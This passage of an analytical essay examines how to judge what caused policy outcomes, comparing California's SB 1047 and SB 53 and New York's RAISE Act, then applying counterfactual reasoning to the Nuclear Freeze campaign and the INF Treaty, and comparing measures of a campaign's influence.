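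These explanations lead to different advice. If Newsom signed because the bill was mild, campaigners should begin with a modest proposal. If the first defeat prepared the success, they should begin with an ambitious one and expect it to fail. Those who credit the coalition would look for a friendly company before writing anything, and those who credit federal politics would wait until Washington was doing little. The outcomes of the two bills fit all four explanations equally well, so they can't show which advice is right.

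### Seven unknowns and one equation

A little arithmetic shows why more careful reading of the two bills can't settle the matter. Score a veto as 0 and a signature as 1, and suppose that each of the seven changes added a fixed amount to the score. Call these amounts *b*₁ to *b*₇. The two bills then tell us only that:

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ + *b*₄ + *b*₅ + *b*₆ + *b*₇ = 1

The lighter duties could account for the whole 1, or each of the seven changes could account for a seventh. The new federal politics could even have made a signature less likely, contributing −0.5, while the lighter duties contributed 1.5. Infinitely many combinations add up to 1, and the two cases give no reason to prefer one of them.

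Finding all seven amounts would take at least eight cases, because each case after the first adds one equation. Even a hundred cases wouldn't be enough if companies supported every mild bill and opposed every strict one, because we couldn't separate the effect of company support from the effect of mildness.

The causes are even harder to identify if the changes worked only in combination. Suppose a governor signs a bill whenever every condition in some set of the seven is present, and vetoes it otherwise. The set could contain anywhere from one condition to all seven, so there are 127 possible sets (2 to the seventh power, minus the empty one). Assuming that public opinion did change, SB 1047 had none of the conditions and SB 53 had all of them, so all 127 sets are consistent with both outcomes.

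### New York's RAISE Act

The obvious remedy is to add a third case, such as the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York legislators passed in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents, but its penalties were much higher, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). City & State (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53. Legislators agreed to rewrite their bill on that model, with a few stronger provisions, and she signed it on 19 December. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), the agreed penalties were up to $1 million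 for a first violation and $3 million after that. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers.

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December after legislators had agreed to make it milder. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the agreed changes were not yet in the text she signed. A New York governor can sign a bill after agreeing changes with legislators, who enact them later. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* calls these changes chapter amendments. Both houses passed Hochul's amendments early in 2026, and she signed them on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). A researcher who looked up the December text would find a strict bill with a governor's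 signature, and might mistake the case for evidence that a bill doesn't have to be mild to become law.

The RAISE Act weakens some explanations of how frontier AI laws pass. New York had no earlier veto of its own to learn from, so a state doesn't always have to see a frontier AI bill fail before it can pass one. Newsom's personality and Wiener's skill can't fully explain how such laws pass either, since neither man was involved in New York's decision.

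The RAISE Act also counts against the idea that a governor needs an expert report, but how strongly depends on what counts as having one. If New York matched SB 53 on the other six conditions but lacked a report of its own, that would rule out every set that includes the report, leaving 63 of the 127. But Hochul borrowed a law that built on California's report. If that counts as having one, the RAISE Act rules out none of the sets.

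New York's law does not show which of the leading explanations was decisive in California, because a milder bill, company support and federal inaction were all present in New York too. Hochul, like Newsom, got a milder bill. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the result. Hochul also signed during the Trump administration, when no federal law on frontier AI existed.

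New York also brings several differences that the California pair lacked:

- **A law to copy:** By December 2025 California's law was already on the books. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment because companies would not face a patchwork of state rules. Newsom could not have offered them that advantage in 2024.
- **A way to rewrite the bill:** Hochul could bargain over the text after legislators had passed it. If Newsom had been able to do this, SB 1047 might have become a weaker law in 2024 instead of a famous defeat.
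- **Federal hostility:** A week before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. She therefore faced active opposition from the federal government as well as its failure to legislate.
- **The local industry:** By Newsom's count, California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so its governor had more to lose by upsetting them.

So the third case adds one equation and at least four new unknowns.

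### When one case helps to cause the next

The method of difference uses the failed case to show what would have happened to the successful one without the supposed cause. This works only if the first case did not affect the second, a condition that two bills by the same author in consecutive years do not meet.

At least four of the seven differences (the duties, the liability, the company positions and the report) resulted partly from the first bill's failure. The veto led to the expert report. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 draws on both SB 1047 and the report. Anthropic wrote that it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 before deciding to support SB 53. Wiener, the sponsors and Newsom had also all spent a year learning what the others would accept.

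A doctor has a similar problem when a patient doesn't improve on one drug and then recovers after taking another. The second drug may have worked, but the first may have acted slowly or made the second more effective. Comparing the patient's condition after each drug doesn't show which one to give the next patient first.

Similarly, a campaigner can't conclude from the two bills that Wiener should have introduced SB 53 in 2024. Newsom might have signed it a year sooner. Or the companies might have fought it as hard as they fought SB 1047, because there would have been no expert report and no stricter bill to compare it with.

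The defeat may also have done harm. Two months after the veto, Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, predicted that opponents of AI safety bills would be more effective next time, because they now knew each other and knew which arguments to use. The passage of SB 53 doesn't clearly refute this, because he was mainly worried about the prospects of comprehensive legislation, and SB 53 lost its audits and most of its penalties before it became law. Without the fight over SB 1047, California might have passed a stronger law in 2025, or it might equally have passed none.

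On the day of the veto, the sponsors of SB 1047 credited the bill with bringing AI safety to the front of a national movement (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). This shows that they did not invent the idea after winning. But campaigners who have just lost usually find something encouraging to tell their supporters, so the statement is weak evidence that the defeat helped.

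New York's case is partly independent of California's. Its legislators passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before the final California report and several weeks before Wiener expanded SB 53, so they could not have copied California's law, although they knew about SB 1047. But Hochul's decision in December depended heavily on California's law. The RAISE Act is therefore better evidence about what legislators will approve than about what persuades a governor to sign.

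### Lieberson's objection

Comparing two bills would have a deeper problem even if they were independent. In *Small N's and big conclusions*, the sociologist Stanley Lieberson (1991) argued that anyone who applies Mill's methods to a few cases has to assume that causes always produce their effects, that the researcher has measured everything correctly, that the outcome has only one cause, and that causes do not interact. He thought these assumptions were normally unrealistic for social life.

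The first assumption rules out chance. Suppose Newsom had a 60 percent chance of signing either bill, whatever it contained, with the outcome depending on who reached him that week or what was in the news. He would then sign one and veto the other 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A researcher comparing the two bills would find many differences between them, but none would explain why one passed and the other failed.

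Researchers can easily mismeasure a bill's strictness. How strict the RAISE Act was on the day Hochul signed it, for example, depends on whether a researcher reads the text or the agreement behind it. Assuming a single cause is no safer, since Newsom could have signed one bill because it was mild and might also have signed a strict one after a frightening accident.

Interactions between causes can mislead even a researcher who finds more cases. Suppose Newsom would sign only a mild bill, and only while the federal government was not acting. If he had also vetoed a mild bill in 2024 and a strict one in 2025, mildness would seem to make no difference in 2024, when he vetoed both bills, and federal inaction would seem to make no difference to strict bills, which he vetoed in both years. Someone looking for a single cause would dismiss both factors, although together they explain all four decisions.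 Mill made the same point about tariffs, noting that a prosperous nation might combine several advantages while each of its poorer neighbours had only some of them.

### What a close pair can rule out

The two California bills are more useful for testing a claim that a particular obstacle always blocks a policy. If both bills faced the obstacle and one became law, the claim is false. One sound counterexample is enough, so the seven differences between the bills don't affect the test.

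SB 53 shows that Newsom was willing to sign a law on catastrophic AI risk, and that such a law could pass in the state where most of the leading companies have their headquarters. After the veto, it was reasonable to doubt both. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 to the end, so opposition from trade groups can't always stop a bill. Nor does a threshold based on computing power always prevent a bill from becoming law, since SB 53 has one even though Newsom had criticised one in his veto message.

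The comparison is valuable because the two bills had the same author, governor and industry, and were only a year apart. This makes the success much harder to explain away than one in a small state with no AI industry, which could be dismissed on the grounds that California is different. The concessions of August 2024 also show that giving ground to industry is not always enough to win a signature.

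These tests apply only to claims about what always happens. Trade groups may still make a veto more likely, and a computing threshold may still lose a bill some support. Mill also warned against the opposite mistake of dismissing a factor because an outcome occurred without it. The factor isn't always needed, but it may still have helped where it was present. Even if Hochul managed without an expert report of her own, Newsom's report could still have persuaded him.

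Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 can't show that outside audits were the obstacle. SB 1047 required them and failed, while SB 53 dropped them and passed, but so much else changed at the same time. The comparison might lead a cautious campaigner to leave audits out of the next state bill, yet Illinois legislators have since passed an audit requirement, according to Qureshi's summary of the interview with Revanur.

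## What would have happened without the campaign

When no second case is similar enough to compare, a researcher can still ask what would have happened in the first case without the campaign. Anyone who credits a campaign has already answered that question, at least implicitly. The claim that protesters brought about a treaty implies that without the protests, governments would have signed a weaker treaty, a later one or none.

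The American Nuclear Freeze campaign shows how hard it is to judge what would have happened without a campaign. In the early 1980s its supporters called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles. Harrison thinks the campaign helped make the treaty possible. Others credit Western missiles, President Reagan, a war scare or the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

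### Imagined cases and real ones

Fearon (1991) argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers who can't run experiments can test a causal claim in only two ways. They can imagine the same case without the cause and work out what would have followed, or they can look for similar real cases that lacked the cause.

A study of one treaty with five possible causes, like the comparison of the two California bills, has too few cases to separate the causes. Fearon argues that a researcher who can't find more real cases has to imagine them.

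Fearon showed that comparing real cases also depends on a counterfactual. Suppose governments restricted a technology in 60 percent of the countries with large protests and in 20 percent of the others. The 40-point gap is the effect of protest only if 20 percent of the governments that faced large protests would have acted without them. If people in those countries were already more worried, and half the governments would have acted anyway, protest added only 10 points. This problem arises because protests are not assigned to countries at random.

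An imagined case has no percentages to compare, so claims about it have to be supported by facts about the case and by general principles, for example that politicians avoid positions that will lose them an election. Sometimes this is plenty. As Fearon points out, we don't need a survey to conclude that a bullet through the heart killed someone.

Ranking two causes is harder, because it takes at least two imagined cases. To argue that protest mattered more than Gorbachev, someone would have to describe the 1980s with the protests but a different Soviet leader, then with Gorbachev but no protests, and explain why a treaty was more likely in the first case.

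### What makes a counterfactual believable

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as parlour games, and people do tend to imagine whatever suits their argument. In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published a set of rules meant to prevent this. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, and Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, later revised them. Most of the rules come down to five requirements:

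- The change should be precise. "If Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived 1914" could mean that the assassin missed or that nobody attacked, and Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently to each.
- The change should be small. To imagine the 1980s without Reagan, Lebow would move the bullet that hit him in 1981 by a few millimetres, not invent a different result for the 1980 election.
- The change should be compatible with everything else assumed. John Mueller imagined a Cold War without nuclear weapons but kept the Cuban missile crisis, although the Soviet Union would have had little reason to send conventional missiles to Cuba.
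- The chain of consequences should be short. Lebow invented a five-step story in which a longer life for Mozart prevents both world wars, and even if each step had an even chance, the whole story would have a chance of only about 3 percent.
- General evidence should support the links. Levy cites a statistical study in which successful assassinations of leaders affected the likelihood of war but failed attempts did not, which makes it more credible that a different leader would have chosen differently.

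Scholars disagree about how strictly to apply these requirements. In a later essay, Fearon proposed considering only causes that are close to their effects in time and place. Lebow objects that this would rule out many of the most useful questions. He also doubts that political science has enough established theory to meet the last requirement. Levy agrees that firm laws are scarce but would accept other evidence, such as documents that record what leaders planned to do in various circumstances.

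Following the rules doesn't guarantee agreement either. Lebow thinks the First World War would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination. Levy replies that German leaders feared Russia's growing power and would probably have gone to war within a few years anyway. Lebow accepts that such rules can eliminate poor counterfactuals but can't prove that a good one is true.

It makes sense to imagine the 1980s without the Freeze campaign even if the campaign was bound to arise. Fearon argues that whether an event had to happen has no direct bearing on what it caused. People who make the common objection that the campaign was inevitable need to show that removing it would also have changed something else that affected the treaty.

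### How the INF Treaty came about

The dispute began with the SS-20, a Soviet missile that could reach Western Europe but not the United States.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1979 | NATO offers to negotiate limits on medium-range missiles and threatens to deploy new American ones if the talks fail |
| January 1981 | Reagan takes office with many advisers who distrust arms control |
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes the "zero option": the Soviet Union removes its medium-range missiles and the United States deploys none |
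| April 1982 | Reagan says that nobody can win a nuclear war, and tells protesters "I'm with you" |
| March 1983 | Reagan shelves the zero option and proposes equal numbers of missiles |
| November 1983 | NATO rehearses the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer; the first American missiles arrive; Soviet negotiators walk out |
| January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union |
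| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet at Reykjavik but fail to agree |
| February 1987 | Gorbachev stops insisting that a missile treaty must also restrict Reagan's planned missile defences |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty |

The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Brookings (2016) puts the number eliminated over the next three years at 2,692.

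The Freeze campaign peaked well before this. According to Harrison, its supporters collected several million signatures and won referendums in nine states, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution. Even larger movements in Western Europe opposed both the SS-20s and the planned American missiles.

#### Five explanations

In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, the historian Lawrence Wittner argues that public pressure was decisive. Much of the evidence comes from Reagan's officials. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, recalled setting up a group from several departments to counter the Freeze and telling its members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, said that Western European governments were "scared to death" of their voters. The officials' testimony is more credible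 because few of them had reason to flatter the protesters.

George Bush, Reagan's vice president and successor, gave the opposite explanation in 1992, saying that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that peace through strength had worked. The Soviet Union would indeed have had much less reason to give up its missiles without American ones to remove in return. The historian Stephan Kieninger explains that NATO had planned from the start to build up in order to negotiate. But Soviet negotiators left the talks when the American missiles arrived, and Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders later denied that American strength had intimidated them. Their denial is weak evidence, since they would hardly have wanted to admit it.

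Others attribute the treaty to Reagan's own views. He told the Soviet foreign minister in 1984 that he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. When Gorbachev proposed abolishing them in January 1986, Reagan welcomed the idea, to the dismay of his national security officials. This account explains why Reagan signed the treaty despite having such hawkish advisers, but not why his administration showed so little interest in arms control when it took office.

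Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), emphasises the events of autumn 1983. In her account, Reagan sought better relations because he feared accidental war after learning that some Soviet officials might have mistaken the Able Archer exercise for preparations for a real attack. The January speech came only two months after the exercise, and more than a year before Gorbachev took power. However, Wittner reports that Jack Matlock, who wrote the speech, had joined the White House staff some months earlier and heard then that Reagan had decided to negotiate. The war scare may have strengthened a decision he had already made.

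The last explanation is that Soviet policy changed. Thomas Risse-Kappen's *Did "Peace through Strength" End the Cold War?* (1991) used the INF Treaty to test the claim that Western firmness forced the Soviet Union to give way. It gave more weight to Gorbachev's new ideas about security and traced the zero option partly to domestic politics in West Germany.

Scholars explain Gorbachev's change of course in different ways. Brooks and Wohlforth's *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* stresses material pressure from changes in global production, which is different from pressure from American missiles. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* argues that international groups of scientists and doctors influenced Soviet arms policy. If so, some of the credit given to Gorbachev also belongs to activists, though not to the Freeze campaign in particular.

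#### Comparing stages of the same case

Before imagining anything, a researcher can compare different stages of the dispute. Lebow calls this intracase comparison.

| | Protest | American missiles in Europe | Gorbachev in power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 to November 1983 | At its peak | No | No | Talks but no treaty |
| November 1983 to March 1985 | Declining | Yes | No | No treaty |
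| March 1985 to December 1987 | Past its peak | Yes | Yes | Treaty |

No treaty followed within two years of the biggest protests or within sixteen months of the missiles' arrival. Either might have worked more slowly, but neither was enough to bring quick agreement with the Soviet leaders of the time. The timing suggests that Gorbachev was the decisive factor.

But the stages are not independent, a problem Lebow warns about in such comparisons generally. Gorbachev inherited the American missiles and the zero option, so the table doesn't show what he would have achieved without them. No stage has Gorbachev in power without earlier protests, so a researcher has to imagine that case.

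### What "no Freeze campaign" would mean

Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, wrote the appeal that launched the Freeze in 1980. We can easily imagine history with only that appeal removed, but this small, precise change may not tell us much about protest. Wittner attributes the outburst of protest to public anxiety about the administration's nuclear build-up and its loose talk of nuclear war. Those fears would have remained without the appeal, and someone else would probably have organised the people who had them.

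Levy uses the term "redirecting counterfactual" for an event that would have put history back on its old course. His example is the Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965, which many people consider an important cause of the American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that Pleikus were like streetcars, because anyone who missed one could catch the next.

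A replacement campaign might have been smaller or slower, or have chosen a less popular demand than a freeze. Forsberg and the other founders contributed the difference between that campaign and the real one. This difference should matter to a funder deciding whether to support a new group in a crowded field, but it is a poor measure of what protest achieved.

To remove the fear as well, we need a reason why Americans weren't afraid. The obvious one is that the administration built fewer weapons and spoke more carefully. That change fails the test of compatibility because it also removes part of the Western build-up, which is one of the rival explanations for the treaty. If no treaty followed in this imagined history, we couldn't tell whether the missing protest or the missing weapons were responsible.

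There are at least two other versions between these extremes:

| Missing from the imagined history | Still present | What probably follows |
|---|---|---|
| The Freeze's founders | Public fear; European protest | Another American campaign |
| All organised protest in the United States | Public fear; European protest | The zero option still appears, but Congress faces less pressure |
| All organised protest in the West | Public fear; both sides' missile programmes | NATO may never propose the zero option |
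| Public fear | Depends on why people were not afraid | Too uncertain to say |

The evidence that the American Freeze campaign influenced the INF Treaty is fairly weak. Reagan traced the zero option to "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". On the night he announced it, Richard Burt, a senior American diplomat, joked to a European campaigner that the government had got the idea from her movement's banners. The proposal, which eventually became the treaty, would probably have existed without any protest in the United States.

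The Freeze's influence is easier to see in the talks on long-range missiles. The administration wanted 200 new MX missiles, but Congress paid for only 50 and expected serious negotiations in return. McFarlane said the White House needed "an arms control policy worthy of the name" to get the money. Those talks led to a different treaty, START I, which came after Reagan left office. They may have helped the INF talks by making the White House more willing to negotiate, but the Freeze's effect on INF would then be more indirect.

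For the Freeze to have led to a deal, campaigners had to worry the White House in 1982, the White House had to soften its position, that position had to survive the breakdown of talks in 1983, and a new Soviet leader had to accept the offer. The claim that the Freeze prompted officials to go on a speaking tour is much less interesting but much safer. It is almost as certain as Fearon's bullet example, because it involves only one step and the man who ran the tour confirmed it.

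General evidence can support some of the links. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, combined statistics with case studies and found that antinuclear protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control during the Cold War. This makes it more believable that the Freeze pushed Reagan towards negotiation. But Knopf studied willingness to enter talks, and Reagan's negotiators discussed medium-range missiles for two years without reaching agreement. The result also depends on the kind of assumption Fearon identified, since a frightening crisis could both set off protests and make a president want to negotiate.

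#### No treaty, or a different one?

The imagined outcome needs to be precise too. "No INF Treaty" could mean that both sides kept all their missiles, or that they agreed to keep only some. Officials considered several such compromises. In 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, suggested to his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the woods that the United States give up its planned Pershing missiles in exchange for fewer Soviet SS-20s. Reagan's offer of March 1983 would also have left missiles on both sides.

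Some historians would consider only alternatives that people at the time wrote down. Levy and Lebow think this is too strict because it excludes accidents and unrecorded ideas, but the options officials discussed are still a good place to start. Those options suggest that, without any Western protest, the most likely alternative to a complete ban was a partial one. In that case, protest could have made the treaty much stricter even if some agreement was coming anyway.

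The campaign could also have made agreement harder. The zero option asked the Soviet Union to remove about 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to deploy missiles that the United States had yet to build. Thomas Graham, an arms control official, said the administration proposed it to make sure the talks failed. Richard Perle, who devised it, denied this, but recalled that the defence secretary was afraid the Soviets would accept. If European protest had not made the zero option useful as a popular slogan, the two sides might have reached a modest deal earlier. That deal could have reduced tension sooner, or left hundreds of missiles in place for decades.

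### Where the test breaks down

So far the question has been whether there would have been a treaty without the campaign. Even a certain answer could mislead, because the test goes wrong when a treaty has more than one cause. Suppose there were only two, protest and Gorbachev:

| Protest | Gorbachev | If each was enough | If both were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Treaty | Treaty |
| Yes | No | Treaty | No treaty |
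| No | Yes | Treaty | No treaty |
| No | No | No treaty | No treaty |

Only the first row happened, and the result there is the same in both columns.

If protest and Gorbachev were each enough to produce the treaty, it was overdetermined. Removing either one alone would have changed nothing, so by this test neither was a cause. Yet if both had been removed, there would have been no treaty. Musgrave gives an everyday example in *Counterfactuals and Policy Interventions*, in which either coffee or a bike ride can make someone feel alert. A person who had coffee and went for a ride this morning could have skipped either one and still felt alert, but it would be silly to conclude that neither works.

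Mueller argues that memories of the Second World War and the fear of another conventional war were enough to maintain the long peace between the superpowers, which made nuclear weapons redundant. Even if he is right, the weapons might also have been enough by themselves. Fearon points out that to claim the other causes were more important, Mueller would need to imagine a second history, with nuclear weapons but without those causes.

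If both causes were needed, the test gives full credit to each. Protesters could truthfully say there would have been no treaty without them, and so could Gorbachev. Their shares add up to 200 percent, and every further necessary cause adds another 100. A foundation that asked five grantees whether a law would have passed without them could count the same law five times.

The history of the zero option fits this second pattern better. European protest gave Western governments a reason to propose it, though some of them didn't want it. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, recalled going along with it in the hope that the Soviets would never accept. When Gorbachev removed the main obstacle in 1987, George Shultz, the American secretary of state, thought that backing out would be "political dynamite". Western governments might not have made the offer without the protests, and it might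 never have taken effect if Gorbachev hadn't accepted it.

The test also counts accidents as causes, even though they are not strategies. If Reagan had died when he was shot in 1981, there might have been no treaty in 1987, so the test could count his survival as a cause of the treaty. Fearon suggests two ways to exclude such accidents. One is to count only causes that would regularly produce the result, and the other is to ask whether the event made this outcome much more likely than the many others that could have followed. Public pressure meets the first criterion more easily than a failed assassination does.

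Researchers can avoid some of these problems by imagining the case without protest, then without Gorbachev, then without both, and comparing the results. They can also ask whether the campaign changed when the policy passed or how strict it was. If economic trouble would have forced the Soviet Union to accept a ban by 1990 anyway, a campaign that brought the ban forward by three years still had influence.

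Few causes guarantee an outcome, so it also helps to think in probabilities. Suppose protest alone gave a 60 percent chance of a treaty, and Gorbachev alone gave the same. If the two worked independently, together they would give an 84 percent chance (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). Removing protest would still lower the chance by 24 points, to 60 percent, and removing both would lower it to zero. The effect of one cause therefore depends on which others are present, and a campaign that looks almost useless beside a powerful ally might be essential without one.

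### Do inside and outside routes complement each other?

Inside and outside routes complement each other if using both adds more than the two would add separately. Harrison thinks they do, having found cases in which experts and the public were both active. But both routes could have helped in those cases without either making the other more effective.

The difference is easier to see with invented chances of passing a policy:

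| | Neither route | Inside only | Outside only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes strengthen each other | 5% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Routes work separately | 5% | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Routes replace each other | 5% | 35% | 35% | 40% |

In the top row, each route alone adds 5 points, but the two together add 35. A funder with money for only one route would do almost no good alone, and should look for someone else to pay for the other. In the bottom row, either route alone adds 30 points and the second adds only 5 more, so the funder should choose the cheaper one and spend the rest on another problem. The two routes together add 35 points in both rows, so no number of cases in which campaigners used both can show which row is true.

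The best evidence would be a set of cases that covers all four columns and was chosen without regard to whether the policy passed. The issues would also need to have had similar public support and similar opposition before the campaigns began.

Evidence from inside a single case can also help if it shows one route making the other more effective. Shultz warned Reagan that Congress would not fund important weapons "without meaningful negotiations", and that allied support would also become a problem if arms control failed. Shultz favoured talks and was using outside pressure to argue for them, and Reagan then restrained the hardliners in his administration. That supports the idea that protest can strengthen people inside government. The evidence would be stronger if Shultz had made the same case earlier, without the pressure, and lost.

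The zero option is a more awkward example of cooperation between the routes. Protesters supplied the demand, but Perle, the insider who turned it into a formal proposal, was their opponent. He had told the press that he didn't believe arms treaties would produce a safer world, and he was trying to take away the protesters' best slogan. The plan worked out in their favour only because the Soviet leadership changed.

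In February 1987, Gorbachev decided to separate the missile treaty from the dispute over missile defences. According to Wittner, antinuclear activists had advised him to do this, and he told the Politburo that it would be a response to world public opinion. The advice and public opinion may both have influenced him, each reinforcing the other. Or he may have wanted the treaty for economic reasons and mentioned public opinion because it made a concession easier to defend. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would want to know whether he had rejected the same advice before and, if so, what had changed since.

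People who work on AI policy could collect this kind of evidence as they go. For example, CeSIA's co-founder credits press coverage with many of the organization's private meetings. To test this, CeSIA could record every meeting request, including those officials refused, and compare the acceptance rate before and after major coverage. It would also need to note what else was in the news, because an AI accident could both attract reporters and make officials want to meet.

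## Putting a number on a campaign's influence

Wittner thinks public pressure was decisive for the INF Treaty, while Harrison thinks the Freeze campaign helped to make it possible. It is hard to tell how far apart they are, because neither "decisive" nor "helped" has a definite size. Harrison went further than most writers and gave a percentage range for each outcome, in a survey limited to cases where protest might have mattered. These are eight of the estimates:

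| Outcome | Estimated influence of protest |
|---|---|
| More ambitious British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70% |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, the geoengineering test | 30–60% |
| Europe's halt to GM approvals | 30–50% |
| Reagan's turn towards arms control | 20–40% |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30% |
| Nuclear treaties after the Freeze | 5–15% |
| Kazakhstan's nuclear disarmament | 5–15% |
| Stricter international ozone rules from 1990 | 1–10% |

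The ranges broadly follow the evidence. SCoPEx has a high range because of the timing of the open letter. SPICE, the other cancelled geoengineering experiment, has a range of only 10–30 percent because its principal scientist blamed a conflict of interest. In Kazakhstan, protesters forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989, and the president later acknowledged that they were key to closing the test site. The estimate of 5–15 percent concerns a different outcome, Kazakhstan's decision to give up the weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, so it can be low despite the protesters' success against testing.

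The British percentage is harder to interpret because it depends on the date by which the pledge had to be made. Harrison thinks the protest group Extinction Rebellion brought forward by one to three years a government pledge to reach net zero emissions by 2050. If the pledge was coming anyway, the protests may have greatly raised the chance of getting it by 2019 while hardly changing the chance of getting it by 2025.

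### Heitzig's correction

Harrison published the estimates in October 2023 and at first defined influence as 100 percent minus the probability that the restriction would have occurred without protests. If a restriction had a 30 percent chance of occurring without protests, the influence score was 70 percent.

A reader, Jobst Heitzig, objected a few days later that this treats the restriction as certain once people had protested, when it might still not have happened. Heitzig pointed out that the restriction could have been just as likely without the protests, or even more likely. Under the original definition, a campaign that made no difference would score higher the less likely the restriction was. If the chance was 30 percent without the campaign, the campaign would score 70 percent even if it left the chance unchanged or cut it to 20 percent.

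Harrison agreed the next day and changed the definition to the probability of the event with protests minus its probability without them. Harrison mentioned edits in the reply but didn't say whether the percentages had changed. If they had been calculated under the old definition, they should have fallen, unless success was certain once people protested.

Even with the new definition, another reader, Jamie Harris, took "5–15%" to mean a 5 percent chance with protests and a 15 percent chance without, which would make the protests harmful. Harrison explained that the whole range was an estimate of the difference between the two chances. Harrison calls it a confidence interval but doesn't give a confidence level, so readers can't tell how likely Harrison thinks the true figure is to lie outside it.

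### Three measures of influence

Suppose a policy has a 50 percent chance of passing with a campaign and a 30 percent chance without it, and that it then passes. There are at least three ways to describe the campaign's influence:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison's original measure | 100% − chance without | 100 − 30 = 70% |
| Rise in probability | chance with − chance without | 50 − 30 = 20 points |
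| Chance that the campaign was necessary | (chance with − chance without) ÷ chance with | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |

The last formula is easier to follow with 100 imaginary campaigns of this kind. Fifty succeed. Thirty of those would have got the same result without campaigning, so the other 20 succeeded because of it. If we know only that a campaign succeeded, the chance that it was necessary is therefore 20 in 50.

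*Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an event would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both occurred. It shows that the formula gives the exact value of this probability under two assumptions.

One assumption is that nothing else explains the gap between 50 and 30 percent. Fearon's warning about countries with large protests applies here too. If the places where people campaigned would have had a 40 percent chance of passing the policy anyway, the chance that the campaign was necessary falls to 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent.

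The other assumption is that the campaign never defeats a policy that would otherwise have passed. This is doubtful for protest, which can provoke a backlash. Suppose the campaign defeats such a policy in 10 of the 100 cases. Then only 20 of the 50 successes would have happened anyway, so the campaign caused the other 30, and the chance that it was necessary for a given success rises to 60 percent. In the extreme case, the campaign defeats all 30 policies that would have passed and causes all 50 successes. Without this assumption, the chance can therefore lie anywhere from 40 to 100 percent, and it rises with the number of policies the campaign defeats.

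Courts use similar reasoning when someone blames an illness on exposure to a chemical. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required the exposure to at least double the risk, since it is then "more probable than not" the cause. The campaign here raised the chance of success by a factor of only about 1.7, so it would fail that test. But 40 percent is a minimum if campaigns can also hurt a policy's chances, and the probability that this campaign caused the success could still be above half.

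Harrison's original question, how likely the policy was without the campaign, can also be read more charitably to mean how likely this particular success was to have happened anyway. The answer is then 30 of the 50 successes, or 60 percent, and subtracting that from 100 gives 40 percent, the chance that the campaign was necessary. Heitzig's objection is right if the question is meant to set aside the fact that the policy passed. In that case the answer is 30 percent, and subtracting it from 100 gives 70 percent.

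#### The historian's figure and the funder's

A historian asking whether the campaign brought about the policy needs the 40 percent, because the historian already knows the policy passed. A funder deciding whether to pay for a similar campaign doesn't know whether the policy will pass, and needs the 20 points. If the funder values the policy at £10 million, a campaign that raises the policy's chance of passing by 20 points is worth up to £2 million. The funder also doesn't need to assume that campaigns never do harm, because the 20 points are already net of any policies that campaigns cause to fail.

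The two figures can be very different:

| Chance with campaign | Chance without | Rise in probability | Chance it was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20 points | 40% |
| 95% | 75% | 20 points | 21% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 points | 75% |

The campaign in the bottom row probably caused its own success, and its leaders could honestly tell donors so. But if all three campaigns cost the same and their policies were equally valuable, it was less than a tenth as good an investment as either of the others. Funders who reward groups for clearly causing a victory may end up paying for campaigns that are unlikely to succeed. That can be sensible when the policy would prevent a catastrophe, but funders should do it knowingly.

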